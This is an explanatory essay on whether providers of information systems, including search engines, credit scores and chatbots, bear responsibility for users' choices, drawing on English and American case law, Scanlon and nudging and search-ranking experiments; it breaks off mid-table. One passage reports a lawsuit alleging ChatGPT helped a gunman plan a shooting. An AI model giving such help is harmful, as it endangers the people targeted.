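# Is an AI That Only Provides Information Responsible for What People Do With It?

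## The argument that whoever only informs is not responsible

According to the information-only argument, a person or company that merely supplies information is not responsible for what somebody else decides to do with it. A map publisher or a racing tipster could make this argument, and companies that run search engines, social media feeds, credit scores and chatbots now make it about their software. Call whoever builds or runs such a system the provider, and whoever receives the output and makes the decision the recipient. The argument then runs as follows:

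1. The system only supplies information.
2. The recipient is free to accept or reject it.
3. If a free choice stands between the information and the outcome, the provider did not cause the outcome.
4. So the provider is not responsible for the outcome.

Companies seldom write out all four steps, but the pattern is easy to recognise. Google ends the AI-written health summaries above its search results with "This is for informational purposes only", according to a Guardian investigation reprinted as the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. In *You and the Algorithm*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's head of global affairs, rejected the picture of feed users as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". The German credit bureau SCHUFA calls its score "merely a decision-making aid" and says that its contractual partners make the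 decisions. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that when a widow sued OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University, the company replied that ChatGPT had given "factual responses to questions" with information from public sources.

An extension of this argument appears in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm. The extension is that a system that only answers questions is safe, because its answers affect the world only through what people do with them. Such a system is usually called an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world "except by answering questions". The claim that an oracle is safe is stronger than step 4, because a provider might be blameless for a disaster that its answers led to and still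 not be safe.

### What "responsible" can mean

A hiker asks a farmer which path leads to the village. The farmer points left, and a rotten footbridge on that path gives way under her. The farmer is causally responsible if his answer helped to bring about the fall, whatever he knew or intended. Moral responsibility concerns blame. He deserves some if he knew about the bridge and didn't tell her, and probably none if a storm broke it an hour before. Legal responsibility depends on local law, and a paid mountain guide who gave the same answer might well owe the hiker more than the farmer does. Answerability is the duty to explain oneself. The hiker can fairly ask the farmer why he sent her that way, and he owes her a reply even if it clears him.

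Lawyers distinguish responsibility from liability, which means having to pay compensation or accept punishment, for example. Some use the two words as synonyms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating legal responsibility as one condition of liability. In that usage, a provider can be responsible without being liable if another condition is not met.

Step 3 of the argument is about causing, while step 4 is about responsibility of an unspecified kind. Moving from one to the other requires assuming that people are responsible only for what they cause. English and American law mostly follows that assumption but makes exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, people are not usually liable for failing to prevent a harm, but they can be if they hold a special position, have taken on the task or created the danger themselves.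 A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown, for example, is in a different position from a sunbather who does the same. The four steps don't settle whether a company that invites health questions from the public is more like the lifeguard or the sunbather.

### But-for causes and intervening choices

The most common legal test of causation is the but-for test, under which something is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the farmer had pointed right, the hiker would not have fallen, so his answer is a but-for cause of her fall. The test is too broad, because the hiker's decision to take a holiday and the farmer's birth are also but-for causes of her fall.

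Courts therefore add a second requirement, proximate or legal cause, meant to exclude causes that are too remote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it has no comparably crisp definition. Courts variously require that the harm be foreseeable, that its connection to the act be direct, or that the route from act to harm not be freakish, and these formulas sometimes give different results. Legal scholars also disagree about whether the requirement concerns causation or policy. Anyone who defends step 3 needs this requirement, since information very often passes the but-for test.

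An intervening choice is a free decision by another person that comes between the provider's act and the outcome. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer where to find the spray paint, and the customer goes home and sprays insults on a neighbour's wall. Most people would say that the customer did this, not the assistant. The law reaches the same result through a doctrine that lets a later human act "break the causal chain" if it meets certain conditions. The later actor must act voluntarily, without coercion, and be a responsible agent, which rules out small children and the very drunk. The act must contribute causally to the harm and be seriously culpable, which usually means intentional, sometimes reckless, but not merely careless. The person whose responsibility is in question must not have supplied the motive.

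The customer with the spray paint meets all these conditions. The hiker does not, because she intended no harm and did nothing reckless. The customer would not meet them either if the assistant had spent ten minutes stirring up his anger at the neighbour. Step 3 requires only a free choice, so it is broader than the legal rule it resembles.

### Free to reject, and able to

Step 2 concerns the recipient's freedom, and several of the concepts below describe ways of influencing a person who remains formally free. Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a person, including their order, their wording, the defaults and which options are offered. A canteen manager who puts fruit at eye level and cake behind a pillar probably sells more fruit, even though customers can still buy cake.

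Persuasion and manipulation are harder to tell apart. A friend who warns you off a used car by showing you the repair bills is persuading you, because you can weigh the bills yourself. A dealer who invents a second buyer to hurry you is manipulating you. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that nobody yet has a complete theory of it.

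Reliance is how far and how often the recipient's decisions follow the system's output. A driver who takes every turn on the satnav's route relies on it heavily, and one who switches it on only in unfamiliar towns relies on it less. Neither is necessarily making a mistake. Automation bias is the mistaken tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign.

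Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to stay aware of automation bias. It specifically mentions systems that "provide information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons", which are the systems the information-only argument is about. The requirement is not yet in force; the website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the earliest date.

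People may accept a wrong answer even when they are free to reject it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) attributes much of this to missing warning signs. A crack in a shovel is visible, and a radiologist can see that a patient is breathing during an MRI scan and knows that the image will suffer. AI systems mostly give no comparable signal when they fail, and their confidence scores can be high when the output is wildly wrong. Users then have to rely on general claims about how reliable the system is, and they end up ignoring some good output and following some bad output.

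Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, assumes, more favourably, that people who use AI can judge roughly how accurate its conclusions are. Villiger acknowledges that this is an idealisation, adopted to ask what AI could do for a rational chooser. The assumption matters a good deal for step 2, because users' freedom to reject an answer protects them if they can judge its accuracy, but otherwise they have little idea when to use that freedom. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, sees the same gap in the debate about human oversight. Walter complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people stop worrying about an AI as soon as a human looks over its output.

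### From information to decision

In practice, information falls on a scale from bare facts to decisions, but Step 1 treats it as one kind of thing. British financial regulation is a good example of this scale because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has to tell firms where information stops and advice begins. It does so in *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* and in *PERG 8.29 Advice must relate to the merits*, which includes a long table of sample sentences. Here is one message about an invented company, ABC, rewritten at successive points on the scale and classified using that guidance.

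| Step | What the customer hears | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "ABC shares closed at £4.10 today." | Information |
| Selected facts | "ABC won two big contracts this month." (The speaker leaves out the lawsuit.) | May be advice, if the selection tends to influence the decision |
| Prediction | "If interest rates fall, ABC shares will go up." | May be advice in some circumstances |
| Evaluation | "ABC shares are a very good buy, but it is your decision." | Can be advice |
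| Recommendation | "I recommend that you buy ABC shares." | Advice |
| Decision | "I have bought ABC shares for you, as our agreement allows." | Not advice, because the firm makes the purchase itself |

The customer is free to decide at every step except the last, but the classification changes well before then. The FCA treats advice as advice even if the recipient is free to disregard it. Information becomes advice when the provider adds a comment or value judgement on how it bears on the customer's decision, or makes such a judgement in selecting it. If an investor asks for a recommendation, almost any response is likely to be advice. But plain facts do not become advice merely because a customer takes them into account. These distinctions determine which activities are regulated as advice, not who is to blame when ABC shares collapse.

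Regulators keep adding steps to the scale. Since 6 April 2026, British firms with the right permission have been able to offer "targeted support", meaning suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) introduced it because, by the regulator's estimate, existing markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million consumers.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list four kinds of output from AI systems: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The same software can produce either of the last two, depending on what the recipient does with its output. A recruitment system's suggestion of a candidate is a recommendation if a manager evaluates it, but if the employer applies such suggestions automatically, they "become decisions". The guidelines,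 which are not binding, exclude some purely descriptive software from the definition of AI, such as a dashboard that charts sales without suggesting which products to promote. The Commission writes that systems that do meet the definition are "not passive" and actively affect their surroundings.

Villiger divides the lower part of the scale more finely. An AI can find existing information, such as a list of restaurants within ten minutes' walk. It can generate new information about outcomes, such as an estimate for a court of how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Or it can predict which option the user would prefer, as a streaming service does when it ranks films. With such a prediction, the user no longer has to compare the options, because it already amounts to a suggestion of what to choose.

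### Two questions, and two candidates for blame

People who disagree about the information-only argument are often answering different questions. One is whether informing reduces responsibility. A pharmacist who correctly answers a question about doses seems less responsible for an overdose than a nurse who injects it. If that is right, we need to know why and by how much. The other question is whether the label "information" hides responsibility, since a company can apply it to a product that selects, evaluates and recommends. The answer to both questions could be yes.

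Google's health notice shows why the label needs separate attention. According to the Irish Examiner, users see it only if they click "Show more" and reach the end of the text, where it appears in a smaller, lighter font. Google did not deny this, but replied that the summaries themselves often suggest seeing a professional. Facebook's case is less clear-cut. In a post of 31 March 2021, Clegg called users active participants whose feeds are "shaped heavily by your choices and actions". *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User*, published in Tech Policy Press, objects that users' power to make informed decisions is largely a myth. Yet Clegg did not completely deny responsibility, since he also wrote that companies should be frank about how their algorithms work, give users more control and consider the effects on society when designing products.

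After the Florida lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesman told NBC News that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", a remark quoted in the IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. Taken literally, this is a claim about a product. The fact that nobody holds a satnav responsible for a crash does not excuse a manufacturer who knew that its maps were wrong. Whether an AI could ever deserve blame depends on what sort of thing it is. But the dispute is mainly about the people who build, sell and deploy it, and their responsibility depends on what they knew, what they could have foreseen and what they chose to do.

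Different technologies test different steps of the argument. Search engines and feeds test step 1, because somebody has to decide what comes first. Credit scores, court risk scores and medical software test step 2, because a bank, judge or doctor who is free to disregard the output may still follow it nearly every time or be unable to check it. Experiments on chatbots that persuade and advise are also relevant to step 2. Lawsuits over ChatGPT mainly concern step 3, because a user's own act comes between the answer and the harm. Studies of whom people blame when an AI only gave advice concern the move from step 3 to step 4. Oracles test the argument's extension to safety, and the hardest cases for it are predictions that change the probability of what they predict because people act on them, such as a forecast of a bank's collapse that reaches the bank and all its depositors.

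## Can giving someone information cause what they then choose?

According to step 3 of the information-only argument, a provider did not cause an outcome if someone else's free choice came between the information and the outcome. The best-known defence of a rule close to this one is in *Causation in the Law* (first published in 1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Judges often appeal to a common-sense idea of cause when they explain their decisions. Hart and Honoré thought that judges might really be applying the idea of cause that people use outside court, whereas most legal scholars dismiss these appeals as a cover for policy decisions.

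### Why a deliberate act seems to end the search for causes

Suppose a barn burns down after a stranger sets fire to the hay. The fire also needed oxygen, dry weather and an unlocked door, but almost anyone explaining it would mention only the stranger. Honoré gives a reason for this in his 2001 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation. The most persuasive explanations of an event point to something abnormal or to a deliberate act designed to bring the event about. Hart and Honoré apply the same criteria to responsibility. On this view, the "broken chain" is only a metaphor, since the farmer who left the door unlocked didn't burn down the barn but is still a but-for cause of the fire.

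Honoré also explains why people should want such a limit. A student who passes an exam has usually needed help from a parent and a teacher, and perhaps from a doctor and a grant. If everyone whose help was necessary had an equal claim to the result, the success would no longer be specially the student's. Honoré argues that people would lose part of their sense of identity if they had to share all their successes and failures in this way.

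The publisher of a tide table could use this reasoning if a smuggler consulted the table before landing a cargo. The conclusion is less clear when the provider influences the decision itself. Honoré notes that the law often imposes responsibility on people who advise, encourage, help, deceive or misinform others. We would naturally say that someone who coerces or deceives another person causes them to act. We would not usually say this of someone who gives advice, but Honoré regards advising as at least analogous to causing. So even in his theory, a provider who did not strictly cause the recipient's act may still be responsible for it.

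Advice is also a problem for the but-for test. An investor may buy a share because her broker, her brother-in-law and a newspaper all praised it. She might have bought it without the broker's praise, but even she may not know whether she would have. Honoré answers that advice can contribute to a decision without being necessary to it, because people often act on several reasons that are sufficient only together.

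On Hart and Honoré's account, we stop tracing causes at a deliberate act only if the person meant to bring about the outcome. The hiker on the rotten footbridge did not intend the outcome, and neither does a patient who takes an overdose because a website printed the wrong number of tablets. The account therefore helps a provider argue that it did not cause the harm when somebody knowingly used its information to do harm, but that argument is much weaker when the information was wrong and misled the person who relied on it.

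A provider's intentions matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry mentions a common-law maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. A publisher of tide tables would be easier to hold responsible for smuggling if he had printed them to help smugglers.

Other scholars reject the whole approach. Suppose a careless motorist injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives the pedestrian the wrong treatment. Hart and Honoré would ask whether the treatment was abnormal enough to break the chain of causation. Their critics find this test too vague to decide a disputed case and would rather ask whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of bad treatment. They also see no good reason why criteria for explaining an event should settle who pays for it. If they are right, step 3 is really a proposal about who should bear a risk, and a company that relies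 on it needs to explain why the user should bear that risk.

### Scanlon's principle, and why he weakened it

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reached a conclusion similar to step 3 from the theory of free speech. In a 1972 paper he defended what he called the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under this principle, two kinds of harm cannot help justify a legal restriction on speech: the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of the speech, and the harm done by acts people perform because the speech led them to think those acts worth performing. If a pamphlet convinces a reader that taxation is theft and he stops paying, the government may not cite the lost revenue as a reason to ban the pamphlet.

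Scanlon did not deny that speech causes such harms. His principle, as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, explicitly covers harms that "would not occur but for" the speech. His argument was about government authority, which he thought was legitimate only if citizens could accept it while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Autonomous people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh competing reasons. They could not let the state suppress an argument merely because it might persuade them, since they would lose material they need to make those decisions.

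The principle protects people who give others reasons to act, but not people who give them the means to do what they already wanted. Scanlon's example of such means was a recipe for nerve gas. The MIT notes question whether this distinction holds. If somebody tells a robber that a particular bank has lax security, is that a reason to rob it or a means of robbing it? Is a person who talks the robber into the job really less responsible than the getaway driver?

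Scanlon's distinction is a problem for companies that defend themselves by saying they only supplied facts. The combination of a safe is a bare fact, but it is also a means of opening the safe, so his principle doesn't protect supplying it. The principle gives its strongest protection to attempts at persuasion, such as a speech about the wickedness of banks, even one full of evaluation and recommendation. By contrast, the British regulator's scale from information to advice attaches the lightest duties to facts.

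Scanlon later called his early theory "mistaken in important respects" in *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, and Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, explains one of the mistakes. He had assumed that any justification for restricting speech must treat the audience as autonomous and "therefore responsible for their own beliefs", which he came to find "implausibly broad". If that were always true, a government could not forbid a company to advertise sugar pills as a cure for arthritis, because the buyers would be responsible for believing the advertisement.

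Scanlon still accepts the principle for public discourse. Citizens have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with the power to ban misleading political speech would threaten that interest. But a ban on false commercial advertising may not threaten the audience's interests and may even serve them. Scanlon assumed in the 1972 paper that audiences are responsible for their own beliefs, whatever the kind of speech, but in the later paper he concludes this only where it protects speakers and listeners.

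That change affects step 3, which also infers the recipient's responsibility directly from their freedom. On Scanlon's later view, we would have to ask what purpose it serves to make the recipient responsible in a given setting. Doing so may serve a good purpose when the recipient is reading political arguments, but it's harder to see whom it would help when they are reading an incorrect dose.

Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, draws on the early paper to defend wide tolerance of speech that leaves the listener's choice intact. He counts threats and physical obstruction as interference with another person, but not a civil argument that the person is making a mistake. Hostile speech and economic incentives fall somewhere in between. He acknowledges the objection, however, that coercion "is not the only kind of harm". A provider that fully respects a recipient's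 freedom can still injure him with a wrong answer.

### The mountaineer's knee

English judges have had to decide how much compensation is owed for such injuries. The leading case is *South Australia Asset Management Corporation v York Montague*, usually called SAAMCO, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1996. Valuers had carelessly told lenders that properties were worth far more than they were. In his judgment, Lord Hoffmann gave an invented example that lawyers still discuss. Lord Sumption quotes it at the start of the UK Supreme Court's decision in *BPE Solicitors and another v Hughes-Holland* (2017).

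A mountaineer planning a difficult climb worries about his knee. His doctor examines it carelessly and tells him it is fit. The mountaineer would have stayed at home if he had known the truth, but he goes, and a falling rock breaks his arm. The injury is a foreseeable result of mountaineering and has nothing to do with his knee.

The doctor's carelessness is a but-for cause of the broken arm, and anyone could foresee that a climber might break an arm. But Lord Hoffmann thought the doctor should not have to pay for it. The mountaineer had asked about only one of the dangers of the climb, and the rock would still have hit him if his knee had been as sound as the doctor claimed.

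The doctor does not have to pay for the mountaineer's broken arm, but would have been liable for the fall if the knee had given way on the rock face. In both cases the mountaineer freely chose to climb, and did so because of what the doctor told him. So his free choice cannot explain why the doctor isn't liable for the broken arm. Liability depends on whether the harm resulted from the doctor's answer being wrong.

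Lord Hoffmann turned this into a general rule. Someone with a duty to take care in providing information for another person's decision is responsible, if negligent, only for the consequences of the information being wrong. Someone with a duty to advise on what to do must consider all the potential consequences of doing it and, if negligent, is responsible for all the foreseeable loss. Under this rule, the doctor would have had to pay for the broken arm if he had taken on judging whether the whole expedition was wise.

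Courts normally limit liability to the consequences of whatever made the act wrongful. Lord Hoffmann used an example from Hart and Honoré to show how unusual the alternative would be. A legal system could make an unlicensed driver responsible for every consequence of having driven, including accidents unrelated to the missing licence. Such a rule would be intelligible and might deter people from driving without a licence.

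### Pricing a wrong valuation

The appeal that gave SAAMCO its name shows how the rule works with money. According to Estates Gazette's *South Australian Asset Management Corporation v York Montague Ltd*, the lenders lent £11 million to developers who planned to build 422 flats on a wharf in London's Docklands, and took a mortgage on the site as security. The developers defaulted without building the flats, and the site sold for less than they had paid for it. The valuer, York Montague, had overstated the site's value by a factor of three.

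| York Montague appeal | Amount |
|---|---|
| Valuation | £15 million |
| True value when valued | £5 million |
| Loan | £11 million |
| Overvaluation, which set the upper limit on damages | £10 million |
| Lenders' loss, including the fall in the market | Less than £10 million |
| Loss within the valuer's responsibility | All of it |

To make this calculation, a court first works out how much worse off the lender is than if it had never made the loan. It then excludes whatever the lender would have lost even if the valuation had been right. York Montague's mistake left the lenders with £10 million less security than they thought they had, so £10 million was the most the mistake could have cost them. Since their loss was smaller, all of it counted.

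The result would have been different if the valuer had made a smaller mistake. Suppose the site had really been worth £12 million, and the lenders had then lost £7 million when the market collapsed. The valuer would have been responsible for £3 million, the difference between £15 million and £12 million, and the lenders would have borne the other £4 million. They would have lost that much even with an accurate valuation, because they had chosen to take the risk of a fall in the property market.

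Several academic lawyers have criticised the limit for failing to separate the two risks. In the real York Montague appeal, the overvaluation was so large that the valuer also had to pay for losses caused by the fall in the market, which was not his fault. Lord Sumption conceded that the method "may be mathematically imprecise" but defended it on the grounds that the valuer had exposed the lenders to £10 million of extra risk, and that this was a fair upper limit on his responsibility for what followed.

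The reason for the limit matters even more for step 3. In a follow-up judgment, Lord Hoffmann wrote that the limit had "nothing to do with questions of causation". The House of Lords accepted that the lenders would not have lent without the valuations, that a fall in the market was foreseeable, and that the whole loss resulted from the loans, but it limited the damages because of what the valuers had undertaken to do. Lord Hoffmann later admitted that some of his terminology had been loose but did not change his mind about the principle.

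### What was the information for?

Whether a court classified someone as an informer or an adviser could greatly change the damages they owed. In an earlier case that Lord Sumption discusses, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) would take on a book of business only if it could pass $11 million of the risk to others. Its broker reported that he had arranged this, but he had not described the risk fairly to the companies that accepted it, and the cover turned out to be worthless. The reinsurer lost $35 million, about two thirds of which it would have lost even with valid cover. It recovered the full amount because the House of Lords classified the broker as an adviser on the whole transaction.

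Richard Gabriel, the lender in the *Hughes-Holland* case, recovered nothing from his solicitors. In 2007 a builder he knew, Peter Little, told him about a disused heating tower that could become offices. Gabriel agreed to lend him £200,000, assuming that it would pay for the building work. Little meant to use most of it to pay off a bank loan to one of his companies. Gabriel's solicitor drew up the loan agreement from an old template and forgot to delete a statement that the money would go towards development costs. Gabriel read that statement at the signing, and the trial judge found that he would not have lent the money if he had known how Little planned to use it.

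Nobody developed the tower. It sold at auction for £13,000, all of which went on the expenses of the sale, and Gabriel got back only about £8,000 from Little. The trial judge awarded him the rest of his money, but the Court of Appeal reduced the damages to nothing and the UK Supreme Court agreed. Even if Little had spent the whole £200,000 on building work, that would not have been nearly enough to finish the job. A surveyor had estimated the cost of a later and larger version of the scheme at about £468,000, and expert witnesses on both sides thought that too low. Gabriel would still have lost his money, because his mortgage would have been on a half-finished tower.

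The solicitor had agreed to draw up documents, while Gabriel alone had judged that the project was worth the risk. Lord Sumption wrote that somebody who merely supplies material for a client's own wider assessment "has no legal responsibility for his decision". That strongly supports a company arguing that it only provides information. But the solicitor would have had to pay if the false statement itself had caused the loss, so he was still responsible for its accuracy. The decision also concerned only compensation. The solicitor had been careless, and he surely owed Gabriel an explanation even if he didn't owe him money.

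Lord Sumption kept the SAAMCO rule but disliked its labels, "information" and "advice". He wrote that "neither label really corresponds to the contents of the bottle", because professionals usually inform their clients by advising them, and most advice contains information. A valuer usually supplies only part of the material for a decision, while an investment adviser who tells a client which share to buy is responsible for much more. In cases between these two, the extent of a professional's liability depends on which matters they took responsibility for.

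Four years later the court went further, in a case brought by Manchester Building Society, a small mutual lender. The society had bought interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, had told it that it could use "hedge accounting", a method that would keep changes in the swaps' market value from affecting its accounts. This advice was wrong, and once the mistake came to light, the society had less capital than its regulator required and had to get out of the swaps early. Nelsons' *Supreme Court Seeks To Provide Clarity In Relation To The Scope* puts its loss at £26.7 million.

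Grant Thornton admitted negligence but argued that the loss fell outside its duty. Under the old distinction between advice and information, this was a reasonable defence, because the auditor had answered a question about accounting and had not told the society to buy swaps. The Court of Appeal accepted it, but the Supreme Court did not. DLA Piper's *UK Supreme Court revises SAAMCo principle* (2021) reports that the judges called the distinction "too rigid". According to Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, a court now looks objectively at the purpose for which the professional gave the advice. The society needed to know whether it could hold swaps and still satisfy its regulator, and it lost money because Grant Thornton had advised it wrongly on that question.

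On the same day, the court decided *Khan v Meadows*, a real case much like the mountaineer's knee. A woman had asked her doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and a doctor wrongly led her to believe that she didn't. Her son was born with haemophilia and unrelated autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known about the haemophilia, so the mistake was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The doctor had to pay only the costs of the haemophilia, because the consultation was about that risk.

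Hall, Bell and Golightly report in *SAAMCO and MBS v Grant Thornton* that six of the seven judges adopted the purpose test. Lord Hoffmann's question, whether the loss would have occurred even if the information had been correct, is now only a check on the answer. Hargreaves (2026) calls the decision a watershed in negligence law in *Case review*.

The purpose test works better than the old labels when providers choose their own label, because it is objective. A company cannot avoid responsibility merely by describing its answers as information. The purpose of the information can also protect a provider. In 1990 the House of Lords held that a company's auditors were not liable to a bidder who had relied on their report when buying its shares. The auditors had prepared the report to help shareholders exercise their rights in running the company, not to guide investors.

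All these cases involved professionals who had a duty to somebody, usually a paying client. The purpose test helps to decide how far such a duty extends, but it helps much less when a stranger publishes a mistake to the public.

### Charts and mushrooms

American courts have dealt with that situation by asking whether the information is a product. If it is, strict liability can apply, which means the seller must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the seller took all possible care. In the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book.

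The enthusiasts' best argument was a comparison with the aeronautical charts pilots use to land by instruments, which several courts had already held to be products. One of these cases, described in Quimbee's *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*, followed a crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. Another, the California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), arose from the 1972 crash of a small jet near Lake Saranac in New York. The appeal judges rejected the trial court's view that strict liability applied only to things with dangerous physical properties, such as explosives. They found it hard to imagine goods with "more inherent lethal potential" than a chart that leaves out the highest ground near the landing site.

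The Ninth Circuit accepted the chart decisions but refused to extend them to the mushroom book. It compared a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools for finding one's way. A compass is defective if it explodes in the user's hand or leads her over a cliff. The court considered the book more like a manual on how to use a compass, which is "pure thought and expression". The judges suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a tool, which bears on whether a chatbot's output is a product.

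This comparison is not very convincing. A forager who holds a mushroom next to a picture is using the book much as a pilot uses a chart, and a wrong picture can also kill her. The court's concern for free speech was a stronger reason. Authors might stop writing about beekeeping or tree-felling if they had to pay for every accident regardless of fault. The enthusiasts proposed limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous physical activities, but the judges did not think they could draw that line. They also held that publishers have no general duty to check the accuracy of their books. Putnam did not have to print a warning that the book was incomplete either, because it would have had to check the contents to know what to warn about.

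Putnam escaped liability because of the value of publishing ideas and the limited part it had played. The court did not argue that the enthusiasts had freely chosen to eat the mushrooms. That choice would have been a poor way to tell the cases apart, because the pilots had also chosen to follow their charts. A publisher that plays a larger part can lose this protection. The judges mentioned *Good Housekeeping*, which another court had held liable for a defective product after the magazine examined it and gave it a seal of approval.

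A Californian radio station broadcast the whereabouts of a travelling disc jockey, apparently correctly, and encouraged teenagers to race to each new location for a prize. Two teenagers speeding after him caused a fatal accident, and in 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the station. If any free choice by a recipient were enough to clear the provider, the station would have won, since nobody made the teenagers speed. But the station had given them their motive, and they were at worst careless or reckless, with no intention of killing anyone. The court limited its decision to the unusual facts, and the Ninth Circuit later distinguished the case because it saw no resemblance between the contest and a publisher's work.

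### Dividing the responsibility

Step 3 treats causation as all or nothing, so the recipient's choice either clears the provider or makes no difference. When a person's own carelessness contributed to their loss, courts can instead reduce the damages by a percentage. The House of Lords did this in a later valuation case reported by Estates Gazette. A valuer had overvalued a property by £500,000. The lender lost £611,748 and was 20 per cent to blame. The judges subtracted the lender's share from the whole loss, which left £489,398. The valuer had to pay all of this because it was below the £500,000 limit.

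Manchester Building Society had to bear a larger share of the loss. The Supreme Court halved its damages because of its own negligence, but Grant Thornton still had to pay the other half (Conventus Law, 2021). In Gabriel's case, the Court of Appeal would have deducted 75 per cent from the damages if there had been any. None of these judges had to decide whether the provider or the recipient was the only real cause of the loss.

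Step 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form. A recipient's free choice can relieve the provider of all responsibility, most clearly when the recipient knowingly uses correct information to do harm for his own reasons. It can also leave the recipient to bear the risks he took on himself, as it did with Gabriel and the heating tower. But if the provider had a duty to get the information right and the error caused the harm, the recipient's choice will usually reduce the provider's share of responsibility at most.

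## Search results: how the order of answers changes opinions

A search engine seems to fit step 1 of the information-only argument, the claim that the system only supplies information. Unlike a valuer or a doctor, whose statements can be wrong, a search engine traditionally makes no statement about its subject. It lists other people's pages, and the company chooses only which pages to list and in what order. Step 1 would be true of search engines if that choice could be neutral, or if it made no difference to what people think.

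### Every list has a first item

Suppose 4,000 web pages match a search for a plumber in Leeds. Few people will ever look at the 3,000th result, whatever rule sets the order. Alphabetical order would help a firm called AAA Plumbing, and putting the newest pages first would help whoever edits their site most often. Random order would treat the plumbers equally in the long run, but most searchers would never see the good ones. Search engines sort by relevance, which means engineers have decided how much weight to give to links from other sites, location and other factors.

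A ranking can be neutral in that it applies the same rule to every page and nobody designed the rule to favour anyone. It will still influence people unless they pay no attention to order. Companies that call their results neutral can usually defend only the claim that their rule is impartial, while step 1 requires something closer to having no influence.

Research on choice architecture gives some idea of how much presentation matters in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 publications on changes like the canteen manager putting fruit at eye level. It found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the nudged group does more of the encouraged thing than about two thirds of the comparison group.

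That average is probably much too high. Journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, so a summary of published work exaggerates the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04, close to zero. But they found that the effects varied a good deal, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

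DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem by obtaining data from every trial that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, published or not. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

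An effect of 1.4 points is small for any one person but could matter to a company with billions of users. These averages are weak evidence about search engines, though, because most of the trials tested things like reworded letters. Ranking a page far down the results keeps most people from seeing it, which rewording a letter doesn't do.

### The search manipulation experiments

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on search rankings with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone in an experiment could open the same web pages, but the order differed. Some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, others saw pages favouring a rival there,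 and a control group saw a mixed order. Afterwards the participants said again whom they would vote for.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015) reports that biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The researchers could also disguise the bias so that participants showed no awareness of it, for example by moving one page that favoured the rival candidate close to the top.

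These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein's group measures the increase in the number of people who favour a candidate as a share of those who favoured that candidate at the start:

shift = (supporters after − supporters before) ÷ supporters before

If 50 of 100 people favour a candidate before the search and 70 do afterwards, the reported shift is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, although the candidate gained only 20 of the 100 people. A rise from 10 supporters to 14 would also be a 40% shift. The measure is legitimate, but a 40% shift does not mean 40% of voters changed their minds.

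Later experiments used the same measure. A 2017 replication with 3,600 people from 39 countries tested whether warnings about biased rankings would reduce their effect. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) moved from elections to three other questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The researchers selected participants who had no strong opinions on these topics. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a single answer, either shown in a box above the search results or spoken by a simulation of Amazon's assistant Alexa.

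| Experiments | Participants | What they saw | Reported shift |
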